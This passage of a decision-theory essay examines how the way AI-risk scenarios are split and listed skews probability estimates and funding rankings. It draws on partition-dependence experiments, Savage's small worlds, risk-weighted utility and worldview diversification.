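| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Most of the missing share went to the problems that were still listed. In the first student group, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

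Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students were. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", while students who saw the same diagram moved about 16%. But only 16 mechanics saw the shortened diagram, so the difference could be partly luck.

In the 1978 experiments, people judged a branch of the diagram more important when it was shown as two branches. A funder makes the same change when it splits misuse into biological and cyber misuse.

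### Why the number of lines matters

One explanation is that people forget causes that aren't listed. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) found evidence for this, and also evidence that people are confused about which heading a cause belongs under.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that forgetting can't be the whole explanation. They asked people which business school would top the next *Business Week* ranking. People gave schools other than Wharton a higher total probability when Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford each had their own line, but not when those schools were only named within the single answer "a school other than Wharton". Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every line the same probability (the "ignorance prior") and then adjust too little for what they know.

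*Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes Fox and Clemen's test of this idea on MBA students who had studied probability. The students judged where two stock indexes, the NASDAQ and Jakarta's, would end the year. Each index came with a list of four ranges, but one list had a single range for "4,000 or below" and the other split it into three. Each student's telephone number determined which index went with which list, so the students could see that the choice was arbitrary.

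Fox and Clemen ran a similar test on members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study or practise decision-making methods. They asked how many members the society would have in five years and listed five ranges. One version of the list had a single range for "more than 1,000", and the other split it into four.

| Question | Median answer with one line | Median answer with several lines |
|---|---|---|
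| Jakarta index at 4,000 or below | 25% | 75% |
| NASDAQ at 4,000 or below | 25% | 50% |
| Society has more than 1,000 members | 12% | 27% |

The students knew almost nothing about the Jakarta index, and their median answers matched an equal split exactly. They knew more about the NASDAQ, and their answers about it depended less on the list.

A simple model helps to compare these results:

judged probability = *w* × (event's share of the lines) + (1 − *w*) × (what the person really believes)

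*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (Clemen and Ulu, 2008) uses a model of this kind. If *w* and the underlying belief are the same for both lists, two answers are enough to calculate them. The weight on the equal split is 1 for the Jakarta index, 0.5 for the NASDAQ and 0.25 for the decision analysts. These figures are rough because they compare the medians of different people, but they suggest that knowledge reduces the effect without removing it.

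The wording of a question can also suggest a list. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked students for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, and the median answer was 30%. When they asked for the probability that the week's highest temperature would fall on Sunday, the median was 15%, close to one in seven. The first wording seems to make people think of two possibilities, yes and no, which pulls their answers towards a half. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated the 2003 experiments with 603 Americans. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, but the effects were weaker and two of the original results did not replicate consistently.

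### How the list can reverse a ranking

Suppose an assessor puts the total risk of catastrophe at 12% and, having no strong views, divides it evenly among the listed scenarios. Each $1 million spent on an alignment project removes 0.1% of the takeover risk, while the same amount spent on a misuse filter, which blocks dangerous requests to AI models, removes 0.08% of all misuse risk.

If the list contains takeover, misuse and coup, each gets 4%, or 40,000 in a million. The alignment project is then worth 40 risk units per $1 million and the filter 32. If the list splits misuse in two, each of the four scenarios gets 3%, so misuse as a whole rises to 6%. The alignment project is then worth 30 units and the filter 48. The funder would switch from the project to the filter without learning anything about either.

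Most assessors do have some views. Suppose this one really believes that the risk is 5% for takeover, 4% for misuse and 3% for coups. The model gives these values per $1 million:

| Weight on an equal split | Alignment project, three scenarios | Misuse filter, three scenarios | Alignment project, four scenarios | Misuse filter, four scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 32 | 50 | 32 |
| 0.25 | 47.5 | 32 | 45 | 36 |
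| 0.5 | 45 | 32 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 40 | 32 | 30 | 48 |

At the decision analysts' weight, the alignment project ranks higher on both lists. At the weight for the NASDAQ, splitting misuse into separate scenarios produces a tie. The choice of list therefore matters most when assessors know little or when two interventions are close in value. It can't change the order of two projects that each reduce only takeover risk, because any error in that risk raises or lowers both values by the same proportion.

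### Dividing money

The list of options can affect people's allocations even more than their probability estimates. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, asked students at Duke University to divide financial aid among families in six income ranges. One list had five ranges up to $75,000 and one above, while the other had one range up to $75,000 and five above. Students gave families earning $75,000 or less 96% of the aid on the first list and 48% on the second, although they were told that the ranges were arbitrary and that they could give any range nothing.

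An experiment by Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo, which Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe, is closer to a funder's problem. Executive MBA students divided a company's capital among its divisions. The health-care division, which operated only in the United States, got a median of 33% when the list had three divisions. It got 20% when the list split the other two divisions into regions, making six units in all. Nobody had asked these experienced managers to follow the equal-shares rule, but their allocations came close to it.

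Fox, Ratner and Lieb had graduate students choose three bottles of wine from a list grouped by grape or by region. The grouping had less effect on the choices of students who had bought more wine in the past year. In another study, grouping had less effect on people with stronger preferences about snacks and on those who rated the snacks before choosing.

*Diversification bias and partition dependence* (Li, 2022) reports a replication of three of these studies with 607 Americans, which Li and Feldman registered before collecting any data. The financial-aid effect fell from 3.5 standard deviations to 2.1, which is still very large. In a study of donations to charitable funds, the effect fell from 1.3 to 0.4. The grouping of the wines still mattered, but experience with wine no longer made a detectable difference. This is only weak evidence that expertise makes no difference in general. A reviewer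 of the plan, in Peer Community In's *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022), had questioned whether buying more wine makes someone an expert.

One of the original experiments has failed to replicate. Fox, Ratner and Lieb offered people candy from three bowls and found that people were about 50% more likely to choose a type that had its own bowl. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018), in *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, tried this with 300 people in three experiments. They found no clear effect in children and none in adults, even when they followed the original method closely. They dispute that this task reliably produces partition dependence, but not that the effect exists.

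The tendency to divide things evenly can't explain every case, because grouping also affects single choices, which can't be divided. In *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein (2025) had 299 people make single choices, including one charity to receive $10. When the menu listed three animal charities separately and put three environmental charities on one line, 85% chose an animal charity, compared with 53% when the animal charities shared a line. Across four kinds of choice, the average difference was 36 percentage points. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that people took the menu as a sign of what others usually choose.

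Assessors may treat a list of AI risks in the same way. If a respected colleague lists cyber misuse separately, assessors may reasonably infer that the colleague takes it seriously. But that inference is wrong if the colleague split misuse only because two teams needed separate spreadsheets.

### Ways of asking for probabilities

**Using several lists.** A funder can randomly assign assessors to different lists of scenarios. If the alignment project has the higher estimated value on every list, the choice among those lists doesn't affect the decision. Averaging the results is less useful because the average depends on which lists are included. In the example where the assessor spreads the risk evenly, the averages are 35 for the alignment project and 40 for the filter, but adding a third list would change them.

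A better use of the two lists is to estimate assessors' underlying belief with the model. Suppose assessors put takeover at 4.5% with three scenarios and 4% with four. An equal split would give 4% and 3%, so *w* is 0.5 and the underlying belief is 5%. This needs a large panel, because ordinary disagreement between assessors could easily hide a difference of half a percentage point.

The funder could also ask only yes-or-no questions and subtract the answers. Suppose *w* is 0.25 and an assessor believes the risk is 5% for takeover and 3% for coups. By the model, the assessor would put the chance of a takeover at 16.25% and the chance of either a takeover or a coup at 18.5%. Both answers are far too high because the pull towards a half adds 12.5 percentage points to each. Those points cancel when the funder subtracts one answer from the other, leaving 2.25 points, or three quarters of the assessor's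 real belief about coups. If the funder estimates every scenario this way, all the risks shrink by the same proportion and the ranking is correct. Clemen and Ulu developed a correction from a similar property and reported encouraging early results. For rare catastrophes, though, the funder would be subtracting two large, uncertain numbers to get a small one.

Estimating the total first stops it from growing when someone adds an item to the list. The assessor should give the total before seeing any list, since Slovic and colleagues found that people who saw a shortened diagram judged starting failures of all kinds less likely. But the ranking can still reverse, as it did in the example above, where the total stayed at 12%.

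The funder can also ask assessors to estimate misuse as a whole before splitting it. If misuse gets 4%, its two parts must add up to 4%, and the alignment project stays ahead by 40 to 32. The choice of top-level categories can still affect the estimates. In an experiment by Langer and Fox, MBA students divided retirement savings between two investment companies and then among each company's funds. Real estate got a median of 38% when it was one company's only fund, and 20% or 24% when it shared a company with another fund. Estimating in stages makes the numbers consistent, but assessors may still lean toward an equal split at the first stage.

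General training in probability does not seem to be enough, given the results for MBA students and decision analysts. Knowledge of the subject probably helps more. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (Ofir, 2000) found that people who knew more about a fault tree's subject were more accurate and less biased, though they too adjusted incompletely for missing branches. Having assessors write down their evidence on each risk before they see the list may also help, much as rating the snacks first reduced the effect.

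A base rate is calculated from past events, so it doesn't depend on how many scenarios a form lists. Slovic and colleagues found that people thought accidents killed as many Americans as disease did, when disease killed about 15 times as many. A table of death statistics would correct that error however the causes were grouped. For AI risks, a funder can use records of military coups and computer break-ins to help estimate the chance of some steps towards a catastrophe, but it has no record of AI takeovers to count.

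Having a base rate for only one scenario may not stop the ranking from changing with the list. Suppose the assessor puts coups at 3% based on the historical record and spreads the remaining 9% evenly over the other scenarios. With misuse as one scenario, the alignment project is worth 45 units and the filter 36. With misuse split in two, they are worth 30 and 48, so the order still reverses.

### Professional funders

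None of these experiments tested grantmakers on AI risk. Professional funders know more about their subject than most of the participants did, have weeks instead of minutes to make their estimates, and can challenge each other's numbers. Some of the effects also shrank in replication, so applying the largest laboratory figures directly to funders would be a mistake.

Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that professionals are affected too. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb cite a 1999 study by Scharfstein of 165 large conglomerates, which tended to invest too little in strong divisions and too much in weak ones. Office politics could explain this as well as psychology could. The tendency was weaker where managers owned more of the company, so having money at stake may help. But it may not be enough. The Journalist's Resource describes a 2013 study of prediction markets, where people bet on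 future events, and the study's title refers to framing affecting prices "in the Lab and Field".

Funders of AI safety also lack the feedback that helped other experts. A mechanic finds out why the car wouldn't start, and an investor sees where the NASDAQ closes, but nobody can check a forecast of AI catastrophe against a series of past ones. The decision analysts' weight of 0.25 therefore seems a more reasonable guess for these funders than zero.

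Even a weight of 0.25 can change a close decision. Suppose the misuse filter removed 0.11% of misuse risk per $1 million instead of 0.08%. With the assessor's real beliefs, the alignment project would beat the filter by 50 units to 44. With the 0.25 weight, the project would still lead by 47.5 to 44 on the list of three scenarios, but the filter would lead by 49.5 to 45 on the list of four.

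## Is there a neutral way to divide the future into scenarios?

In the experiments on car failures and stock indexes, people leaned towards an equal split even when they had reason to choose a different one. But a careful assessor sometimes has no basis for choosing anything else. Suppose a funder is choosing between audits of AI companies, which would do most good if one project pulls far ahead, and safety agreements between developers, which would do most good if several rivals stay roughly level. The funder has no idea which of these will happen.

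An old rule, the *principle of indifference*, is to give each possibility the same probability when you have no probabilities for them. Here each scenario gets one half. But someone could reasonably split "several rivals" into rivals in one country and rivals in different countries. Each of the three scenarios would then get one third, even if the distinction doesn't affect the value of either intervention.

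| Intervention | Value with one leader | Value with several rivals | Expected value, two scenarios | Expected value, three scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 8 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Agreements | 1 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

*Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson 2022) uses these numbers to show how splitting a state of the world into duplicates can reverse a choice. Audits are better whenever the probability of one leader is above 5/12 (about 42%). One half is above that figure and one third is below it, so the funder's choice depends on how many scenarios it lists.

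### A theorem about choosing without probabilities

The economist Ken Binmore considers this a fatal objection to the principle. If we are completely ignorant, why should we treat a state and its duplicate as two equally likely states? Gustafsson replies that the objection proves too much, because it rules out every plausible rival as well. No rule for choosing without probabilities can meet all five of these conditions:

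- Splitting a scenario into two duplicates doesn't change how two options compare.
- Adding another option doesn't change how two existing options compare.
- If there are only two options, and swapping one option's outcomes in two scenarios turns it into the other, the options are equally good. This applies only if neither scenario is more probable than the other.
- An option is better than another if it is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one.
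- If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

The proof uses three options. Scenario 2 appears here after a split into two duplicates:

| Option | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2a | Scenario 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

1. Before the split, A is worth 2 in scenario 1 and 1 in scenario 2, and B is the reverse. By the swapping condition, A and B are equally good.
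2. They remain equally good after the split, and also after C joins the list.
3. Now compare B and C alone. Swapping B's outcomes in scenarios 1 and 2b turns it into C, so B and C are equally good. Adding A to the list doesn't change that.
4. Since A equals B and B equals C, A and C are equally good.
5. But C is as good as A in scenarios 1 and 2b and better in 2a, so C is better than A. This contradicts step 4.

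Anyone who chooses without probabilities therefore has to give up at least one condition. The best-known rules give up different ones:

| Rule | What it compares | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | Average outcomes | A and B tie before the split, but B wins after it |
| Maximin | Worst outcomes | A and C tie |
| Leximin | Worst outcomes, then the next worst if those tie | A and B tie before the split, but B wins after it |
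| Hurwicz rule | A weighted mix of the best and worst outcomes | A and C tie |
| Minimax regret | The largest shortfall from the best option in any scenario | A and C tie |

A funder could avoid this problem by leaving some options unranked. It would call one option better than another only if that option is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one. This rule breaks only the swapping condition, because it leaves A and B unranked when the condition requires them to be equally good. Gustafsson thinks leaving them unranked would be irrational, since each advantage of one option has an exact counterpart in the other. The funder also could never use the rule to choose between audits and agreements, because each is better in one scenario.

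The theorem doesn't apply to a funder that already has probabilities. Suppose scenarios 1 and 2 have a 50% chance each, and 2a and 2b have 25% each. Step 3 then fails, because scenario 1 is twice as likely as 2b, so swapping their outcomes changes the expected value. A and B each have an expected value of 1.5 and C has 1.75, so there is no contradiction. This agrees with the earlier proof that splitting a scenario leaves expected value unchanged if the probabilities of the parts add up to the probability of the original scenario.

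Rough probabilities are therefore much better than none. To choose between audits and agreements, the funder needs only a reason to think that the chance of one leader is above or below 42%, not an exact figure. But probabilities produced by counting the rows of a spreadsheet don't help, and they look the same there as probabilities based on evidence.

### Counting scenarios by their outcomes

Assigning scenarios equal probabilities would be easier to defend if there were a principled way to count them. Gustafsson considers a method that treats two scenarios as different only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them. Two outcomes count as the same if every rational person would have to be indifferent between them.

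The rule has to cover all possible options, including ones that nobody has proposed. Suppose the funder considered only the proposals it had received, which were for audits and agreements. The two kinds of rivalry would then count as one scenario, and audits would beat agreements by 5 to 4. Now suppose somebody proposes a treaty office, which is worth 3 if the rivals are in different countries and nothing otherwise. The funder would never choose it, because its expected value is only 1, but to evaluate it the funder has to split the scenario, and agreements then beat audits by 5 to 4.

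Counting every possible option avoids this, but Gustafsson admits that it would probably make the number of scenarios explode, because somebody could invent an option whose outcome depends on almost any distinction. For example, a donor could promise $1 million for vaccines if the leading AI company's next chief executive is left-handed, so the funder would have to count left-handed and right-handed successors separately. The scenarios' relative weights would stay the same if this split divided every scenario in two, but it may not apply to futures without a leading company. If the number of scenarios is infinite, the funder can't give them equal shares, because any share above zero adds up to more than 100%, and a share of zero for each leaves the funder unable to calculate the probability of a group.

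Giving equal probability to each of an option's possible outcomes, instead of to each scenario, doesn't work either. In the proof, A and C both have the possible outcomes 1 and 2, so each would get a value of 1.5, even though C is never worse than A and is sometimes better.

Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, asks the more practical question of which descriptions of a decision are useful. A detailed description is less likely to leave out something important but takes longer to use. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella should include the chance of rain and leave out dust storms on Mars, because only rain could change the decision. The person must also be able to judge the distinction. By this standard, a funder should separate the two kinds of rivalry if doing so could change the ranking and somebody can estimate the difference. This is sensible advice about where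 to add detail, but a funder with no evidence still has to find probabilities for the scenarios it keeps.

### Small worlds

A useful description of a choice can still give the wrong answer. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, describes a man called Jones who can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep his money. Each of these three outcomes is really a gamble, even though the description treats it as certain. The convertible will be worth much more to Jones if he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and he would regret buying either car if illness in the family left him short of money. Savage calls the simple description a *small world*. He calls the full description, in which a person makes a single choice about how to live, the *grand world*.

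Savage found that choices in a small world can meet all of his conditions for consistency and still imply the wrong probabilities. The small world is safe only if the average difference in value between any two of its outcomes is the same whichever small-world event happens. If *f* and *g* are two outcomes and *B* is any event in the small world, then:

average of (*f* − *g*) given *B* = overall average of (*f* − *g*)

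The formula for total risk has two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, and treats the difference in value between them as constant. Suppose a funder thinks the rest of the century is equally likely to be peaceful or violent. Preventing an AI catastrophe is worth 30 in a peaceful century and 10 in a violent one, because some other disaster would probably follow in the violent one, so the average is 20. One project lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1 percentage point if the century is peaceful, and another lowers it by 2 points if the century is violent.

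| Project | Value if the funder uses the average of 20 | Value if the funder uses 30 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Helps in a peaceful century | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Helps in a violent century | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Using the average reverses the order, even though the average and the probabilities are both correct. An observer can make the same mistake when inferring what the funder believes. If the funder used the separate values but the observer assumed that preventing a catastrophe was always worth 20, the observer would infer from the funder's choices that the funder considered peace three times as likely as violence.

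Savage thought that people would rarely be misled in this way, but he found no practical test for it, because checking the condition requires knowledge of the grand world. Lotteries seemed safe because the number on a winning ticket normally has no effect on how much the winner will enjoy a car. AI scenarios are less like lottery numbers, since the conditions that make a catastrophe likely, such as hostility between governments, can also affect how good life would be without one.

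The funder can reduce the problem by dividing "no catastrophe" into several outcomes with their own values, but this can take a lot of work. In Bradley's example of health insurance, the same income may be worth more or less to someone who is ill, depending on help from friends, public services and their state of mind. A buyer who wanted outcomes with fixed values would have to specify all of these.

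Binmore (2017) reports in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage said it would be "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, sees an expected utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares a real decision with a gambler's in a game of pure chance. Sometimes the analogy is good, and sometimes other arguments are more convincing. On this view, a funder should trust its ranking more when comparing two ways to secure model weights than when comparing projects whose benefits depend on what the rest of the century is like.

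### Rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes

An expected-value funder can replace several outcomes within a scenario with their average, provided it uses the right average for that scenario. Many risk-averse funders can't do this safely. The philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* is a well-known rule for people who dislike risk. It ranks an option's outcomes from worst (*u*₁) to best, starts with the value of the worst, and adds each improvement multiplied by a weight:

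value = *u*₁ + *r*(chance of at least *u*₂) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(chance of at least *u*₃) × (*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected value. A risk-averse person gives these chances less weight, as in Buchak's usual example, *r*(*p*) = *p*².

Suppose a vaccine programme has a one-third chance each of saving nobody, 1 million people or 2 million people. In millions of lives, its risk-weighted value is (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9, or about 0.56. A funder using this rule would choose the programme over a clinic certain to save half a million people.

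Splitting the best outcome into two duplicates, each with a probability of one sixth, changes nothing, because the step from 2 million to 2 million adds zero. Merging different outcomes does change the result. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg, 2017) shows this with the same numbers. If the funder merges "nobody" and "1 million", the merged outcome has a risk-weighted value of (1/2)² × 1 = 1/4. The programme is then worth 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9, or about 0.44, which is too low, and the funder switches to the clinic. Using the ordinary average of 1/2 for the merged outcome gives 2/3, which is too high.

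Buchak accepts that the rule works only for final outcomes, whose value doesn't depend on any further facts. A funder that cares only whether a catastrophe happens can easily meet this condition, because it has just two outcomes to consider. Its risk-weighted value rises whenever the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises, so with a given budget it would choose the same grants as an expected-value funder, however risk-averse it was. The two funders can disagree if some catastrophes are worse than others, or if the risk-averse funder cares about how likely its own grants are to achieve something.

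### The sure-thing principle

Savage's main argument against rules like Buchak's is the *sure-thing principle*. In his example, a businessman is deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy it even though he doesn't know who will win. Savage's more exact version is that when two options have the same outcome in some scenario, that outcome should not affect how they compare. A funder relies on this condition whenever it compares alignment research with DNA screening and ignores futures in which neither makes a difference.

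The economist Maurice Allais proposed a famous counterexample. Imagine a lottery with 100 tickets and two separate choices:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safer | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Second choice, riskier | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

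Most people take the safe option in the first choice, and many of them take the riskier option in the second. But within each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever option is taken, and without those tickets the two choices are identical, so anyone who chooses this way violates the sure-thing principle. Buchak's rule permits these preferences. If $1 million is worth 1 and $5 million is worth 2, then under the rule the safe option in the first choice is worth 1 and the risky one 0.9901. In the second choice, the riskier option is worth 0.02 and the safer one 0.0121.

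Defenders of the pattern think it reasonable to value certainty for its own sake, which requires judging an option as a whole instead of ticket by ticket. Thoma and Weisberg object that the certainty exists only in the small world, since a person guaranteed $1 million could still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit. When they added a modest amount of uncertainty about the rest of life to every prize, the risky option in the first choice came out ahead, by 0.900 to 0.887. They could restore the usual pattern only by assuming an implausibly predictable life and a high, rather specific level of risk aversion. They tested only some ways of modelling life's uncertainty, so others might suit the theory better. Buchak responds to their criticism in *Replies to Commentators* (2017), and philosophers are still developing the theory, for example in Easwaran's *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected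 utility* (2026).

A funder can choose a method before this debate is settled. Buchak notes that, under plausible assumptions, the two theories lead to much the same choices once the description is complete. Thoma and Weisberg conclude that someone who must use a simplified description would do better with expected value, because the simplification doesn't distort expected value. Even a funder that agrees with Buchak therefore has a reason to rank interventions by expected value when its list of scenarios is short.

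### Scenarios nobody has thought of

A funder's list of scenarios may also omit something important. *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2018) models people who discover new possibilities, such as a planner who chooses a site for a nuclear power plant without having thought of a tsunami. In this model, the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. A funder that adds the 2% chance of an AI-started war from the earlier example therefore reduces all its old probabilities by a fiftieth, instead of taking the whole 2% from "none of these". Alignment research falls from 6 risk units per $1 million to 5.88, and DNA screening from 5 to 4.9. The ranking stays the same, except for interventions that also affect the risk of war.

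Keeping the old proportions makes less sense when the discovery is also evidence about the old scenarios. If the funder thinks of war because it has realized that armies will give AI systems control of weapons, it should probably raise its estimate for coups as well.

Like Ahn and Ergin's model, Dietrich's basic rules allow a person's probability for an event to depend on how it is described. For example, someone might think war between two countries is likely but find it implausible that either would attack the other. Dietrich also gives a stricter rule that forbids this dependence on description.

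A funder that expects surprises can add a *catch-all* scenario, "something not on this list". It can roughly estimate the scenario's probability, perhaps by checking how many of today's main concerns were missing from lists made ten years ago. Estimating what a grant would achieve in the catch-all is much harder, because nobody knows what would happen in it. Suppose the catch-all has a probability of 10%. If spending $1 million on weight security lowered the chance of catastrophe in the catch-all by 0.005 percentage points, the total value of that spending would rise from 8 units to 13. If it raised the chance by the same amount, the total value would fall to 3, below that of DNA screening.

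Assigning every intervention a value of zero in unforeseen scenarios is convenient but hard to justify. A team that can respond to any emergency would probably be more useful in an unforeseen crisis than a system for checking DNA orders. People may also be quicker to imagine futures in which their favourite projects help than ones in which they backfire, so the known scenarios are a poor guide to the unknown ones.

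Some critics conclude that a funder who cares about the long-term future can't tell whether any intervention does more good than harm, and so has no reason to choose one over another. *The Learning Trap* tests this idea with simulated decision-makers. One kept to the status quo whenever it couldn't compare its options, so it never acted in 300 runs and learned nothing. Another was equally uncertain but picked freely among its options, and did as well as a decision-maker with precise probabilities. But in one-off decisions without feedback, best guesses did no better than coin flips.

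Funders of work on AI risk can find out whether auditors detect a loyalty deliberately hidden in a test model, but not whether a particular grant prevented a catastrophe. The simulations therefore give more support to funding projects that funders can learn from than to trusting funders' estimates.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A funder with a complete list of scenarios and their correct probabilities would still have to decide which outcomes are catastrophes. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* traces the term "existential risk" to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it for both the annihilation of intelligent life that originated on Earth and permanent, drastic damage to that life's potential. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* quotes a similar definition from the philosopher Toby Ord: the destruction of humanity's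 long-term potential. Neither definition specifies exactly how much potential has to be lost.

A funder that counted only extinction could get a different ranking from the one in the $90 million example. Suppose takeovers and biological misuse cause extinction but coups and cyber misuse do not. The value of weight security then falls from 8 units per $1 million to 3, while alignment research stays at 6 and DNA screening at 5. With $90 million, the funder would still fund all three. With $60 million, it would fund alignment research and DNA screening, whereas a funder that counted all four dangers would fund weight security and alignment research.

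Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define a catastrophe by how things actually turn out or by what people could expect when it happened. Suppose a dictator seizes power, and there is a 20% chance that people will eventually overthrow the regime and recover fully. If only a permanent loss counts, one in five such coups is not a catastrophe, and coup safeguards are worth 3.2 units instead of 4. If a large fall in the future's expected value is enough, every such coup counts as a catastrophe as soon as it happens. Greaves also asks whether the loss should be one of expected value or of potential. A regime that made a good future very unlikely, but still possible, would greatly reduce expected value while arguably leaving some potential intact.

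Splitting or renaming the scenarios can't settle what counts as a catastrophe. It leaves the chance of catastrophe in each future unchanged, whereas redefining catastrophe changes that chance. The definition depends on what the funder values, and even "extinction" can be defined in different ways. Finneron-Burns argues in *'Humanity'* that what we mean by humanity, and therefore whether and how we should prevent its extinction, often depends on what we value about humans. If people gradually gave way to digital minds that kept their memories and culture, a funder who values the biological species would count this as extinction. A funder who values human thought and relationships might count it as survival and see no reason to fund an intervention that prevented it.

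## Can one ranking serve several worldviews at once?

A funder may be unsure whether digital minds that replaced humanity would count as survival, and no forecast about AI can settle that question. The funder could rank every intervention by the answer it finds more plausible, or it could practise *worldview diversification*, which means dividing its resources among several plausible worldviews (sets of moral and empirical assumptions).

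Coefficient Giving adopted this approach when it was called Open Philanthropy. In 2016 it argued for putting significant resources behind each worldview that it found highly plausible. In 2018 it planned to divide its money into "buckets", each with its own standard for a good grant. It expected the buckets concerned with the long-term future to get at least half of the money, and a bucket for straightforward charity to get about a tenth.

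Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes the four worldviews that now guide the organisation. One focuses on health and wellbeing, often of the world's poorest people, one on preventing global catastrophes, one on scientific and technological progress, and one on animals as well as people. Misalignment, misuse and power concentration would all come under global catastrophes. Even if the organisation is right to divide its money four ways, its argument doesn't justify a separate budget for each kind of AI risk, unless people who worry about different risks also have different values.

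### What a ranking already includes

Coefficient Giving splits its money among worldviews partly because of diminishing returns. Each worldview has a limited number of excellent opportunities, so a funder that put everything into one would end up funding weak projects there while strong ones elsewhere went unfunded. In 2016 the organisation guessed that in some fields ten times the money would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose that is true of ten worldviews, and one is five times as promising as each of the others. Giving all the money to the best one achieves 5 × 2 = 10, while giving a tenth to each achieves 5 + 9 = 14.

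A ranking by marginal value would spread the money across worldviews without separate budgets for each. It would do better than 14 worldview budgets because it would give the best worldview more than a tenth of the money. But it needs a common scale on which one worldview can be rated five times as promising as another.

Coefficient Giving also wants to be able to change direction. If it already has staff and contacts in a field, it can expand there quickly when the evidence changes, and lessons from one field often help in another. A funder can include these benefits in a ranking if it is willing to estimate them. Suppose $5 million of coup safeguards is worth 20 risk units directly. Suppose there is also a 25% chance that the funder learns from this work how to spend the next $30 million at 10 units per $1 million instead of 5, which would gain 150 units. The expected gain from learning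 is 37.5 units, so the first $5 million is worth 57.5 units in total, or 11.5 per $1 million. That ranks it above weight security, at 8 per $1 million.

Risk aversion is not one of the reasons. Coefficient Giving points out that philanthropy has no equivalent of bankruptcy, so a funder can accept a high chance of failure in return for a higher expected impact.

The reason it finds most compelling is that when people disagree about values, there is plausibly no neutral way to decide who is right and no shared scale for comparing what they care about. It admits that this position is controversial in philosophy. Because a ranking can't account for such disagreement, the organisation allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that the result won't maximize impact by any single standard. In 2016 it supported this approach with a thought experiment about people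 with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever gets the money should spend some of it on everybody's most important causes, up to the point of diminishing returns.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

How much of this applies to AI risk depends on what people are disagreeing about. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* distinguishes uncertainty about facts, about values and about how to treat risk, and adds a fourth kind, about how to compromise when worldviews conflict. Here is one way to sort some common disagreements about AI:

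| Question | What it is mostly about |
|---|---|
| How likely are advanced AI systems to resist human control? | Facts |
| How much do AI models help someone who wants to make a biological weapon? | Facts |
| How long would a dictatorship that relied on AI last? | Facts |
| Is a permanent dictatorship as bad as extinction? | Values |
| Is it a loss if future generations never exist? | Values |
| Would a future run by AI systems be worth having? | Both |
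| Is a likely small benefit better than an unlikely huge one? | Attitude to risk |

A funder can average over disagreements about facts. If one adviser thinks alignment research is worth 10 risk units per $1 million, another thinks 2, and the funder trusts them equally, the funder can value the research at 6. This works because both advisers are estimating the same thing, so the funder can treat their estimates like two scenarios with a 50% chance each. Most arguments between people who work on misalignment and people who work on misuse seem to be about facts, since both groups want to avoid the same mass deaths but differ over what is likely to cause them. Power concentration is harder because people also differ over how bad it would be.

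Suppose the funder has equal *credence* (degree of belief) in two moral views. On the "survival view", a coup is a quarter as bad as any other catastrophe. On the "liberty view", it is four times as bad, because people might live under tyranny for a very long time. The values from the $90 million example then become:

| Intervention | Survival view | Liberty view |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | 5.75 | 17 |
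| Alignment research | 6 | 6 |
| DNA screening | 5 | 5 |
| Coup safeguards | 1 | 16 |
| Cyber defence | 3 | 3 |

With room for $30 million in each intervention, the funder should support weight security and alignment research on either view. Only the last $30 million depends on which view the funder holds. It would go to DNA screening on the survival view and to coup safeguards on the liberty view. The funder can therefore spend the first $60 million without settling the moral question.

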